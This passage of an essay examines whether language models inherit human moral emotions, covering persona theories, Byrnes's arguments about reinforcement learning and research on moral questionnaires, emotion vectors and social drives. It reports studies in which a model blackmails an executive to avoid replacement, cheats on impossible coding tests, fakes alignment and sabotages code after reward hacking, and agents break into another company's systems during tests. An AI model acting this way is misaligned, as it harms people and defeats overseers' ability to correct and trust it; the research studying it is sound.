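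Defenders of inheritance can accept this history and still reject the conclusion. Humans used the self as a template for understanding others, but a language model's self may instead be based on others, because the model first learns to predict a great many people and post-training then makes the Assistant from the same material. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of inventing new ones. A model that can already simulate a caring person does not need new mechanisms to behave like one.

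But a model might get less from this kind of inheritance than a person gets from empathy. When another person's pain activates your own response to pain, it activates something you already want to stop. A model's representation of pain is connected to whatever tends to follow pain in text. That is often comfort or help, but it can also be a joke, an awkward silence or, in some stories, satisfaction. Which of these the model produces depends on the character it is simulating.

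A robot arm can illustrate the same point. If engineers trained a metal arm to reproduce recordings of human arms, it might jerk away from a hot stove even though it had no nerves. But they could rely on it to do so only near objects like those in the recordings.

### Predicting a character without sharing its aims

A model that predicts what kind people write need not be kind, just as a detective can predict a poisoner's next move without wanting to poison anyone. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a man, Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets ice cream. An observer with no social feelings learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and may also learn what Ahmed wants. But such an observer will join the queue only if they already like ice cream.

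Byrnes thinks most possible minds would be like this observer, but he makes an exception for today's language models. When a model learns in pretraining that the next letter in some context is "a", it also becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. Humans have no such direct link, because hearing a sentence and moving one's mouth to say it are different operations. People imitate others when something makes them want to, and may avoid skateboarding because someone they despise has taken it up. A pretrained model copies human behaviour without needing a motive, so when it acts kindly, it probably isn't hiding some other plan. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026), Byrnes says he doesn't accept the even more pessimistic view in the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*.

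Marks and colleagues leave the question open and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the underlying model is like a neutral simulation and the Assistant is like a person inside it, so the only aims are the Assistant's. At the other, the model is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. A third possibility is that the model simulates a humanlike actor who plays the Assistant and sometimes distorts the role, as someone playing Hamlet might add a plea for higher actors' pay.

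A simpler mechanism could also cause harm. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be truthful in saying he knows nothing about them, so the system would deceive its users although neither character lies. Even a perfect copy of human guilt would not correct this, because neither character has done anything to feel guilty about.

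There is some evidence against a hidden agent behind the Assistant with its own plans. When text isn't laid out as a conversation, post-trained models usually continue it much as pretrained ones do, without any visible goal. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much. Even if the model has no aims besides the Assistant's, the Assistant's sympathy belongs to only one of the many characters the model can play. People's sympathy often fails too, but a user's prompt can make the model switch to a different character, and people don't change in that way.

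### When rewards outweigh imitation

Byrnes is more worried about what happens after pretraining. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he estimates that imitation explains about 99% of current models' skilled behaviour. He illustrates this with made-up chances that a model will find a difficult mathematical proof: 10^−50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10^47, out of a total increase of about 10^49.5.

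He expects reinforcement learning to matter more as developers try to build systems that go far beyond what people have written. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as grumpiness and incoherence. Suppose the shares are 40%, 2% and 58%. Rewarding kind answers can remove the third share, but the first two look identical to whoever gives the rewards, so their ratio stays at 20 to 1. Rewarding success by any means then favours kindness that gives way when inconvenient. If each round of training gave the treacherous kindness a 10% advantage, it would be as common as the lasting kindness after about 31 rounds.

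That result depends on the advantage being real. Developers have some control over this because they can fix training tasks that reward cheating, although Byrnes doesn't know whether they can remove the advantage completely. Marks and colleagues report that post-training expanded substantially in 2025, but their theory did not seem to become a worse guide to how AI assistants behave. This is their impression rather than a measurement, and they think the theory could still become much less useful. They note that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go.

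A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* offered a different reply. A model that starts by imitating humans might become very determined but keep humanlike goals. Human inventors are determined too, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are left in a sealed virtual world to develop new science and technology for thousands of years. The models would need some way to select which ideas to keep, and he thinks that in the long run the only possible criterion is success in achieving goals. What they had learned from human text would matter less with each century.

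If text gives an AI system only a starting position, further training can move it away from that position, as happened to the second mind in the toy model. If text gives it humanlike motives that also make it resist changes to them, those motives could last. Training could also change what a system means by a word without changing the word itself. The system might still try to be "honest" but no longer count a useful half-truth as dishonest.

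### Cases nobody has written about

Even a model that kept everything it learned from text might lack something that people bring to new situations. Modern writing overwhelmingly condemns slavery, so a model can learn that slavery is wrong without having anything that would have led it to object in 1750.

Byrnes argues that people easily overlook this difficulty. If you ask someone whether a strange future would be an example of "human flourishing", they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. The phrase seems easy to apply to new cases because people consult their own moral reactions each time. An AI system that had learned only the phrase and its associations would have no such reactions. When the associations conflicted, it might choose almost at random, dislike every option, or form a new concept that it didn't care about.

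An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a company learns to use the part of the brain that recognises faces for computing overnight. Parents who need money sign up. The procedure is painless, well paid and reversible, and everyone who agrees to it understands it. The only side effect is that for an hour each morning the parents recognise nobody, and they greet their own children as politely as they would a stranger's. Their small children stop running to them at breakfast and are too young to explain what is wrong. Nobody has ever written about anything like this. The company asks an AI system to help it expand.

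A model that had learned only people's past moral verdicts would compare the practice with cases those verdicts cover, such as working night shifts or selling blood plasma. It would find that the parents consent, are paid well and suffer no pain or lasting injury, so it would approve and start recruiting more parents. Reports of silent breakfasts wouldn't change its verdict, because no accepted rule requires a mother to recognise her child before eight in the morning.

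A model that had acquired the underlying responses might also approve at first. But if it read about a four-year-old who stands in the doorway each morning, waiting for her mother to recognize her, it would react as it does to a neglected child. That reaction would give it a reason to doubt its verdict and ask what was happening to the children. It might suggest that parents stay at the clinic until the effect wears off. If similar reports kept producing the same reaction, it could arrive at a moral rule that nobody had written down.

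A capable model of the first kind could do better than match precedents. It might use what it has learned about how children react when a parent has dementia to predict that most people would find the scene in the doorway distressing. That prediction is still just knowledge, and would affect the model's advice only if the model cared about what distresses people.

Text may teach more than verdicts, however, because it also records how people reached them. To predict memoirs like Clarkson's, a model has to learn how people go from hearing about suffering to condemning its cause, and it might then do the same in a new case. The commenter who favoured learned morality similarly argued that Claude can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions that must come from somewhere. Byrnes replied that he may have been thinking about this part of his argument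 wrongly.

He had already considered the objection that models give sensible answers about bizarre science-fiction scenarios. He doesn't count these scenarios as new, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. A new case would be more like showing the modern world to an ancient Egyptian. The commenter doubted that humans would do well in that case either, since an ancient Egyptian would probably think our morality very bad. People's first reactions to something new can also mislead them, as when something harmless disgusts them only because it is unfamiliar.

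More powerful AI systems would face more of these extreme cases and would create many of them. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* responds to the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. It extends the argument about extreme cases to Claude, arguing that Claude's agreement with humans about today's world gives little assurance about what later versions would find if they searched hard for improvements. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model but expects it to fail for superintelligent systems. No training text contains an example of such a system, so a model would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude would behave, and the result may not be what humanity would want on reflection.

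Developers cannot use ordinary moral questions to tell which kind of model they have built. Both kinds would answer that slavery, theft and lying are wrong, because people have already written those answers down. Researchers would need to test models on truly unfamiliar cases, or in situations where a model has to give up a goal to act on its answer.

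## How closely do language models match people in moral judgement and motivation?

Most published experiments use easier tasks than these. Researchers give models questionnaires written for people, or record a model's internal activity while it reads short moral stories. A few experiments change that activity to see whether the model's conduct changes too. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, and the leading developers have since released more capable ones, so the results apply to those particular systems.

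### Ratings of right and wrong

Many of these experiments use moral foundations theory, which Haidt and other psychologists developed to explain moral disagreement. According to the theory, moral judgement draws on several separate kinds of intuition. The original five are care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity, which includes disgust at degrading acts. Later versions add liberty, or divide fairness into equality and reward for merit. In the United States, liberals give the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly.

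Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenes that a representative sample of Americans had rated for a study published in 2015. In one scene, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models, which included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4.

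Models and people ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order. But on average the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller or older ones.

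Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. He describes his results as preliminary because he used few questions and only one human sample, and he could not tell which stage of training caused the differences.

A model can be far from the average person and still be within the normal human range. If the average American rated the loyalty scenes 2.0, with a standard deviation between people of 0.6, a model that averaged 1.4 would be clearly more lenient than average, but about one American in six would be at least as lenient. Distance from the average also does not show that the larger models judge worse, since Huemer would call a move in this direction progress. But greater capability did not by itself bring models closer to ordinary opinion.

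A single questionnaire may also give a false impression of a model's values. Kirgis cites Nunes and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers to general questions about what matters morally were inconsistent with their ratings of particular scenes.

### Whose morality the models resemble

A comparison with Americans can't show how close models are to people in general. Earlier studies found that OpenAI's GPT models answer moral questionnaires most like people in Western countries, but those studies tested few models made elsewhere. One study suggested that Chinese models had more collectivist values, but its only human participants were 30 Chinese students.

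Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten American and ten Chinese models with people from both countries. They used a moral foundations questionnaire answered by about 1,000 people, and the World Values Survey's 19 questions about which acts can be justified, answered by about 5,000. They measured how closely each model's pattern of high and low ratings matched each person's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

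On both questionnaires, the models matched Americans better than they matched Chinese people, regardless of where the models came from. On the survey questions, the average match was 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, made little difference.

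The survey result is more reliable than the result from the moral foundations questionnaire, which distinguishes the two populations poorly. Even the average Chinese answers on the questionnaire matched individual Americans slightly better than they matched individual Chinese people. Some models refused to answer certain survey questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, and Haslett and colleagues had to leave them out of the main comparison.

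The Chinese government requires models made in China to embed socialist values, so their developers probably did not intend this result. A likely cause is that models learn from much of the same text, a large share of it in English, although the experiment did not test this. If so, agreement among models from rival countries is weak evidence that different minds converge on the same values, just as agreement among countries is weak evidence when they copied the same few leaders.

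The same model can also reach different verdicts in different languages. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 publicly downloadable models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers in each language with answers from speakers of that language. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

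On a yes-or-no test where half the correct answers are yes, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33 on this measure. The low score in Hindi may therefore reflect poor understanding more than a different morality. People's judgements can vary with language too. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) that people were more willing to push a man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. They suggested that a foreign language arouses less feeling.

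The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts. The model that Farid and colleagues examined most closely justified its answers mainly by their consequences in five of the six languages, and appealed more to duties in Hindi. Switching language changed the models' verdicts, but those verdicts had little consistent connection with the moral values of the people who spoke each language.

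### Moral concepts inside a model

Questionnaires mostly test whether a model knows what people judge right. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models also represent moral concepts internally. The study used seven pairs of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each pair consisting of a model that had only been pretrained and its post-trained version.

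As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Yu and colleagues used about 200 scenes for each of the five original foundations, and others in which someone merely broke a social convention. For care, they averaged the positions that a model produced for scenes about care and subtracted the average for other scenes:

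direction for care = average position for care scenes − average position for other scenes

The researchers tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. In all seven pretrained models, posts labelled with each of the five foundations tended to lie further along the matching direction than comparison posts. So the models had learned these distinctions by predicting text, before any post-training.

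The separation was modest. Even at the layer where it was largest, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, depending on the model and the foundation. If both groups of posts are normally distributed, a random labelled post would score higher than a random comparison post about 69% of the time at 0.71 and about 55% of the time at 0.16, compared with 50% by chance.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether these directions influence a model's answers. They used a technique called steering, adding a multiple of one direction to the model's internal activity while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding a larger multiple of a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation roughly in proportion. Steering also shifted political answers in line with research on people, which links loyalty, authority and sanctity to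 conservatism.

The researchers take their results to support the view that morality has several distinct parts and is not all about harm. But they looked for five directions because the theory divides morality into five parts, and another theory might have led them to divide the same activity differently. A model also gives up nothing when it changes an answer on a questionnaire, so these experiments show little about whether moral concepts would stop it from doing something that would help it complete its task.

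Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, warn that a fluent moral answer does not reveal what produced it. They gave one small model 54 moral prompts and used software that describes in words what each of the model's internal units responds to. About 5% of the units the software picked out had descriptions related to ethics. Moral reasoning might also depend on many units with other descriptions, so this low percentage does not show that ethics contributes little to the answers.

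In 31 of the prompts, Dasdan and colleagues varied the trolley problem by changing how the switch worked or who the people were. The model recommended intervening in 19 cases and against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. The researchers suspect that incidental wording may change a model's verdicts by activating morally irrelevant concepts. They could not test this because they recorded the model's activity without altering it.

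### How Anthropic located emotions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used similar methods to connect internal states to behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company has since replaced with newer models. For each of 171 emotion words, including "afraid", "guilty", "sympathetic" and "vengeful", they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion. They told the model not to use the word itself, so it had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

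The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity on its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral conversations. Each resulting "emotion vector" is a direction in the model's internal activity, much like Yu and colleagues' direction for care.

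To check that the vectors were not specific to the stories they came from, Sofroniew and colleagues tested them on a large set of other documents. They also wrote test messages that implied an emotion without naming it. A message about a daughter's first steps activated the "happy" vector, and one about forgetting a mother's birthday activated the "guilty" vector.

In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user mentioned taking, from safe to life-threatening. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. The vectors were therefore responding to what the message meant, as well as to any emotional words in it.

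In the next experiment, the researchers measured the model's preferences by offering it every pair from a list of 64 activities and giving each activity a score based on how often the model chose it. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. When the researchers steered with this vector while the model read about an activity, its score rose by 212 points on average. On the usual version of this scale, the model would then choose that activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points.

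These were still stated preferences. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, reproduced some of the basic findings in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. The emotion vectors in that model also responded to unnamed emotions and changing numbers, and they correlated with the model's preferences. The reproduction covers the first part of the study, which does not include the experiments on misconduct.

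### Desperation, calm and misconduct

In one of those experiments, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

The other main experiment used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In one, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. But the numbers in the tests happened to follow a regular pattern, so a program could pass with a shortcut that would give wrong answers for other lists. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the researchers strengthened or weakened the "desperate" and "calm" vectors.

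| Test | No steering | More desperate | Less desperate | More calm | Less calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, mild steering | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list task, mild steering | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating on seven tasks, steering twice as strong | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

The vectors also tracked the model's behaviour without steering. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was more active in the versions that led to more blackmail. In a programming task, its activation rose as the model's attempts failed and fell once a shortcut passed the tests.

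The blackmail experiment used an early, unreleased version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the released version rarely blackmails. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that this version recognises the scenario as a test too often for the experiment to work. Its lower rate of blackmail may therefore reflect caution during tests as well as better motives.

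The results suggest that the model acquired harmful human reactions along with helpful ones. When the researchers reduced "calm", some of its reasoning read like panic: "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Heightened desperation could also make the model cheat more often while its reasoning still read as composed, so a reader could not have spotted the cause.

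Desperation and calm are not moral emotions in Haidt's sense, because a perfectly selfish creature could feel both. A selfish employee who was desperate to keep his job might also turn to blackmail. These experiments therefore show that humanlike emotional states can drive a model's conduct, but not that concern for others does.

Other results come closer to moral emotion. The "angry" vector was active when the model refused to help make children addicted to a product. It was also active while the model considered, and then declined, a request to get young people on low incomes to spend more on a game with gambling-like features. This looks like indignation on behalf of strangers, but nobody weakened the vector in these cases to test whether the model would then agree. Weakening the "nervous" vector did increase blackmail, and the model's reasoning then contained fewer moral doubts. Something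 like nervousness may have been restraining the model, as fear of doing wrong restrains people.

Warmth had mixed effects in the model and, like human sympathy, needs judgement to correct it. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally suggested coincidence and selective memory, but when the researchers steered it towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift. Steering it away from "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it less likely to flatter users but harsher towards them.

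### What the emotion study leaves open

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion. They did not study whether the model feels anything, and they say their results don't imply that it does. People's emotions involve hormones, heartbeats and facial expressions, which a language model lacks. In Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, researchers at Stanford University call it debatable whether such findings can teach us about biological brains.

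People's emotions also last, so someone who has just had terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors instead followed the emotion relevant to the next few words, and could switch to a fictional character's feelings mid-story. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the Assistant and did not find one, though their methods might have missed it. The model might also produce an effect similar to a lasting state by using earlier parts of the conversation.

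The study also bears on whether a model uses itself as a template for understanding others, as people may. The model represented the current speaker's emotions in nearly the same way whether the speaker was the user, the Assistant or an invented character, but it represented the other speaker's emotions along almost entirely separate directions. When a user was frightened, the Assistant's reply might begin with the representations of "calm" or "loving" active and little activity for fear. This separation may help a model to comfort someone without panicking. It also means that the model does not automatically take on another's distress, whereas people do to some extent in Preston and de Waal's account of empathy.

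It is still unclear whether moral emotions, the third item on the earlier list, motivate language models in the way needed to anchor their values. The emotion vectors affected what the model did, but the researchers did not test whether guilt or sympathy would lead it to give up a value it had acted on.

### What further training changes

An anchor would also have to survive further training. In the evidence so far, post-training changes humanlike traits without removing them. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the pretrained and finished versions of Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts. The patterns of emotion were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for challenging ones. Post-training made the model more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "spiteful". Its preferences stayed much the same, except that it liked harmful tasks less.

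In Yu and colleagues' study, post-training made the representation of care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five moral foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Neither study separated reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning would wear these traits away if developers used far more of it, as Byrnes expects. Transcripts from Sonnet 4.5's reinforcement learning do show that the vectors were active. For example, the "panicked" vector became active when the model could not find a user whose account it had to change.

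Other experiments show that training a model in one kind of bad conduct can also change traits that the training did not target. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, since superseded, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people who had asked about something unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

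In a second version of the training, the users asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same code but did not start behaving badly in other contexts. The difference apparently came from what the examples implied about the assistant, as the persona selection model would predict.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning on real training tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that it also tried to sabotage the research project's code.

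Ordinary safety training then improved the model's behaviour in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but it mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

These results suggest that a model's moral traits are linked, so one change can shift many of them together. That could help developers if good conduct spreads in the same way. But the links don't keep the traits stable, since a few thousand examples were enough to change GPT-4o substantially.

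The shift may be easy to reverse. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a model that had gone wrong in this way. The harmful training seems not to have erased the model's earlier character. However, the researchers chose the examples, so the model did not correct itself.

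A person who has done something shameful may brood on it for years and eventually change. The models in these experiments could not change this way because their weights stayed fixed after training. A fairer test would let a badly trained model influence what it learned next. If it repeatedly chose training examples that undid the damage, and a model with weaker moral emotions did not, that would be evidence that moral emotions help anchor a model's values.

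### Whether models correct their own moral errors

Studies of "moral self-correction" mostly test whether a model can improve its answer when told to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found that sufficiently large models gave less biased answers when instructed to avoid bias. Those models are now very old. Dasdan and colleagues mention later work by Lee and colleagues, who examined six models and found that asking a model to correct itself shifts its internal activity in much the same way as steering does. If so, the improvement comes partly from the request itself.

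Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* that existing methods often rely on superficial cues. A model may reject a remark about shooting immigrants but accept "let's donate a boat for them to go home", even though it is also hostile to immigrants.

They tried to teach small models to recognise what was wrong with such remarks. For a remark without any obvious insult, the training examples worked through several questions:

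1. What actions does the remark mention or imply?
2. What would their consequences be?
3. Which moral foundations are involved?
4. Does the remark respect or violate them?
5. What has to change to remove the problem?

Chen and colleagues report that this training improved the models' corrections, including on kinds of problem they had not been trained on. One test used questions that invite a stereotyped answer, such as which of two people is good at maths when nothing in the text indicates it. The correct response is that there is not enough information.

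This is useful evidence that models can learn a general method for finding moral errors. But people had already decided which replies in the training data were wrong, and another AI system had supplied most of the explanations, so the models learned to detect departures from an accepted standard. None of these studies tested whether models can notice that the accepted standard is itself wrong, as Clarkson's generation had to.

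Researchers could test whether a model can correct a moral error in roughly the way people do. They could train it only on text that treats some cruel practice as normal, with all criticism of the practice removed, and then show it detailed accounts of the victims' suffering. The model would pass if it began to object without prompting and kept objecting when this made its task harder. It would be hard to remove the criticism without also removing everything else that teaches a model about sympathy.

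### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. The agents might have had no moral concern about breaking in, had a concern too weak to overcome a trained drive to score well, or misunderstood what the test permitted. People with ordinary consciences also cheat under pressure, so the attack alone doesn't show that the agents lacked moral concern. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know whether anything like guilt or hesitation was active inside the agents, and whether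 strengthening it would have stopped them.

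## Could human social drives be built into AI, and are they needed?

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked anything like guilt, developers might try to build it in. Steven Byrnes has worked for years on how to do this. He doesn't expect language models to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can. He expects AGI to come from systems that learn continually from reward, as he thinks the brain does, and he believes such systems will be ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent it. He looks to human motives for ideas because, if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently humanlike AI should be able to as well.

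### A learning brain with built-in rewards

In Byrnes's model of the brain, the cortex starts life with almost no knowledge and learns a detailed model of the world. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits that genes specify. These circuits send reward signals that teach the rest of the brain what to pursue. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding and slowing growth.

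In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, first published in 2022, Byrnes concludes that the desire for admiration is innate and not just a strategy people learn for getting other things. He points out that people would be more pleased to learn that a film star admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could help them far more. Children also crave admiration from a very young age, before it brings them any obvious benefit.

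But an innate circuit somehow has to recognise a learned thought. The thought "my friend is in pain" is a pattern of activity in a network that the brain builds through experience, so genes can't specify in advance which cells will represent it. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

Goslings face a simpler version of this problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they learn to recognise an object, which they then follow around. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector picks out anything roughly motherlike and trains another circuit to recognise it, and that this second circuit then stops learning. The object is nearly always the mother, but it can be a boot or a box.

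Byrnes thinks the brain responds to other people's feelings by using the similarity between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. Part of the brain learns when to cringe, such as when a punch is about to land. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" shares some brain activity with "my stomach is getting punched", so it produces a weaker signal to cringe. An innate circuit can detect that signal and respond to it. This resembles Preston and de Waal's account of empathy, but Byrnes stresses that the response may be unkind, such as pleasure at a rival's pain or envy of a rival's happiness.

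This similarity would not produce lasting concern on its own. A brain that learns from reward would soon discover that punches to other people don't hurt, and would stop reacting to them. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the same point about spiders. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. The reaction lasts only if an innate circuit keeps sending real reward signals in response to the thought itself.

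### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

Byrnes attributes much of human social life to a single circuit of this kind. Its effect depends on whether you see another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you |
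| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward leads to compassion, because a friend's relief feels good. But it also gives people a reason to look away, because they can end their own discomfort by ignoring a friend's suffering, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, not really a person, or actually doing fine. If Byrnes is right, people sometimes dehumanise others to escape their own sympathy, and a slave owner with strong sympathy would have had a strong motive to do so.

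Approval reward starts with real encounters, such as feeling good when you are talking to Zoe and she seems pleased with you. Later you get some of the same feeling from imagining what she would think. Byrnes (2025) argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that approval reward leads people to seek status and avoid blame, but also to follow social norms when nobody is watching and take pride in doing so.

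He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the owner notices it following a rule. The robot would learn to want to be noticed following rules, and would deceive its owner when that worked better than following them. The human reward also responds to thoughts, so someone who considers telling a lie can feel ashamed before saying anything.

Approval reward could help explain moral correction because it lets people want to have different desires. A man who enjoys gambling may wish he didn't, because he imagines how he looks to people he admires. Byrnes thinks most wishes of this kind come from approval reward. By contrast, an agent that wants only to cure cancer will want to keep that goal, since giving it up would make a cure less likely. If Byrnes is right, an AI without anything like approval reward would tend to protect its goals even when they were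 mistaken.

But like shame, approval reward pulls people towards whatever their audience values, so it could have kept Ellis in the Klan. The circuit is also still a hypothesis. Rodent studies make it more plausible by showing that cells in the hypothalamus can control innate social reactions, but Byrnes says researchers haven't worked out all the details of how approval reward works in humans.

### What Byrnes would put into an AI

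In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines being asked what rewards to give a powerful, ruthless, brainlike AI. He would include sympathy and approval but leave out schadenfreude and provocation, by making the AI see everyone as a friend. It wouldn't need spite to stop a bully, because sympathy for the victim would be enough. But an AI might have to feel some spite, at least weakly or during training, to recognise it in people.

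He wants AI to have both sympathy and approval reward because sympathy alone could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables and drug them into constant bliss. An AI with approval reward would have a reason not to, because it would take pride in respecting people's wishes.

To install these drives, programmers would first need to find the AI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes suggests letting it watch many videos of people and then searching its internal activity for those concepts, much as Anthropic's researchers found emotion vectors in Claude. The AI would also have to use those concepts when it attended to people, and its rewards would have to depend on the feelings it inferred. Videos could train sympathy, but training a drive for approval would require conversations with real people. Programmers could choose whose approval mattered to the AI.

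An AI that wants a particular person's approval might only learn to seem honest, since seeming honest is enough to win approval. Byrnes would rather base the AI's pride on something it already enjoys. People who love wine tend to admire other wine lovers, and may then become proud of their own expertise. Similarly, an AI that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to admire clear, honest thinkers and take pride in being one. He would ask this "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and to explain the options to people. He admits that this AI resembles him. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less.

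One unsolved problem is whether the AI's gut reactions should keep changing. Suppose it learns them from a system that labels conduct as honest or dishonest. If the AI keeps learning from the labels, it will eventually learn from wrong ones, because new technology will create cases that the system mislabels. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will still change, and eventually its old reactions will no longer mean what they once did.

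A similar problem arises for values. Locking in opposition to torture, for example, would rule out some future moral growth and might make the AI brittle. But without any fixed values, nobody could predict what the AI would eventually want. Byrnes leans towards letting both reactions and values change, as they do in human societies, and trusting the AI to protect what it cares about. This would work only if the AI started with values worth protecting. Byrnes considers it wishful thinking to expect Christiano's basin of attraction to correct a bad start.

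### Training a model to treat others like itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested a much simpler idea on language models, taken from the study of empathy. Their paper, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, cites evidence that extremely altruistic people represent themselves and others more similarly in a part of the brain involved in empathy. The researchers trained three publicly downloadable models to do something similar.

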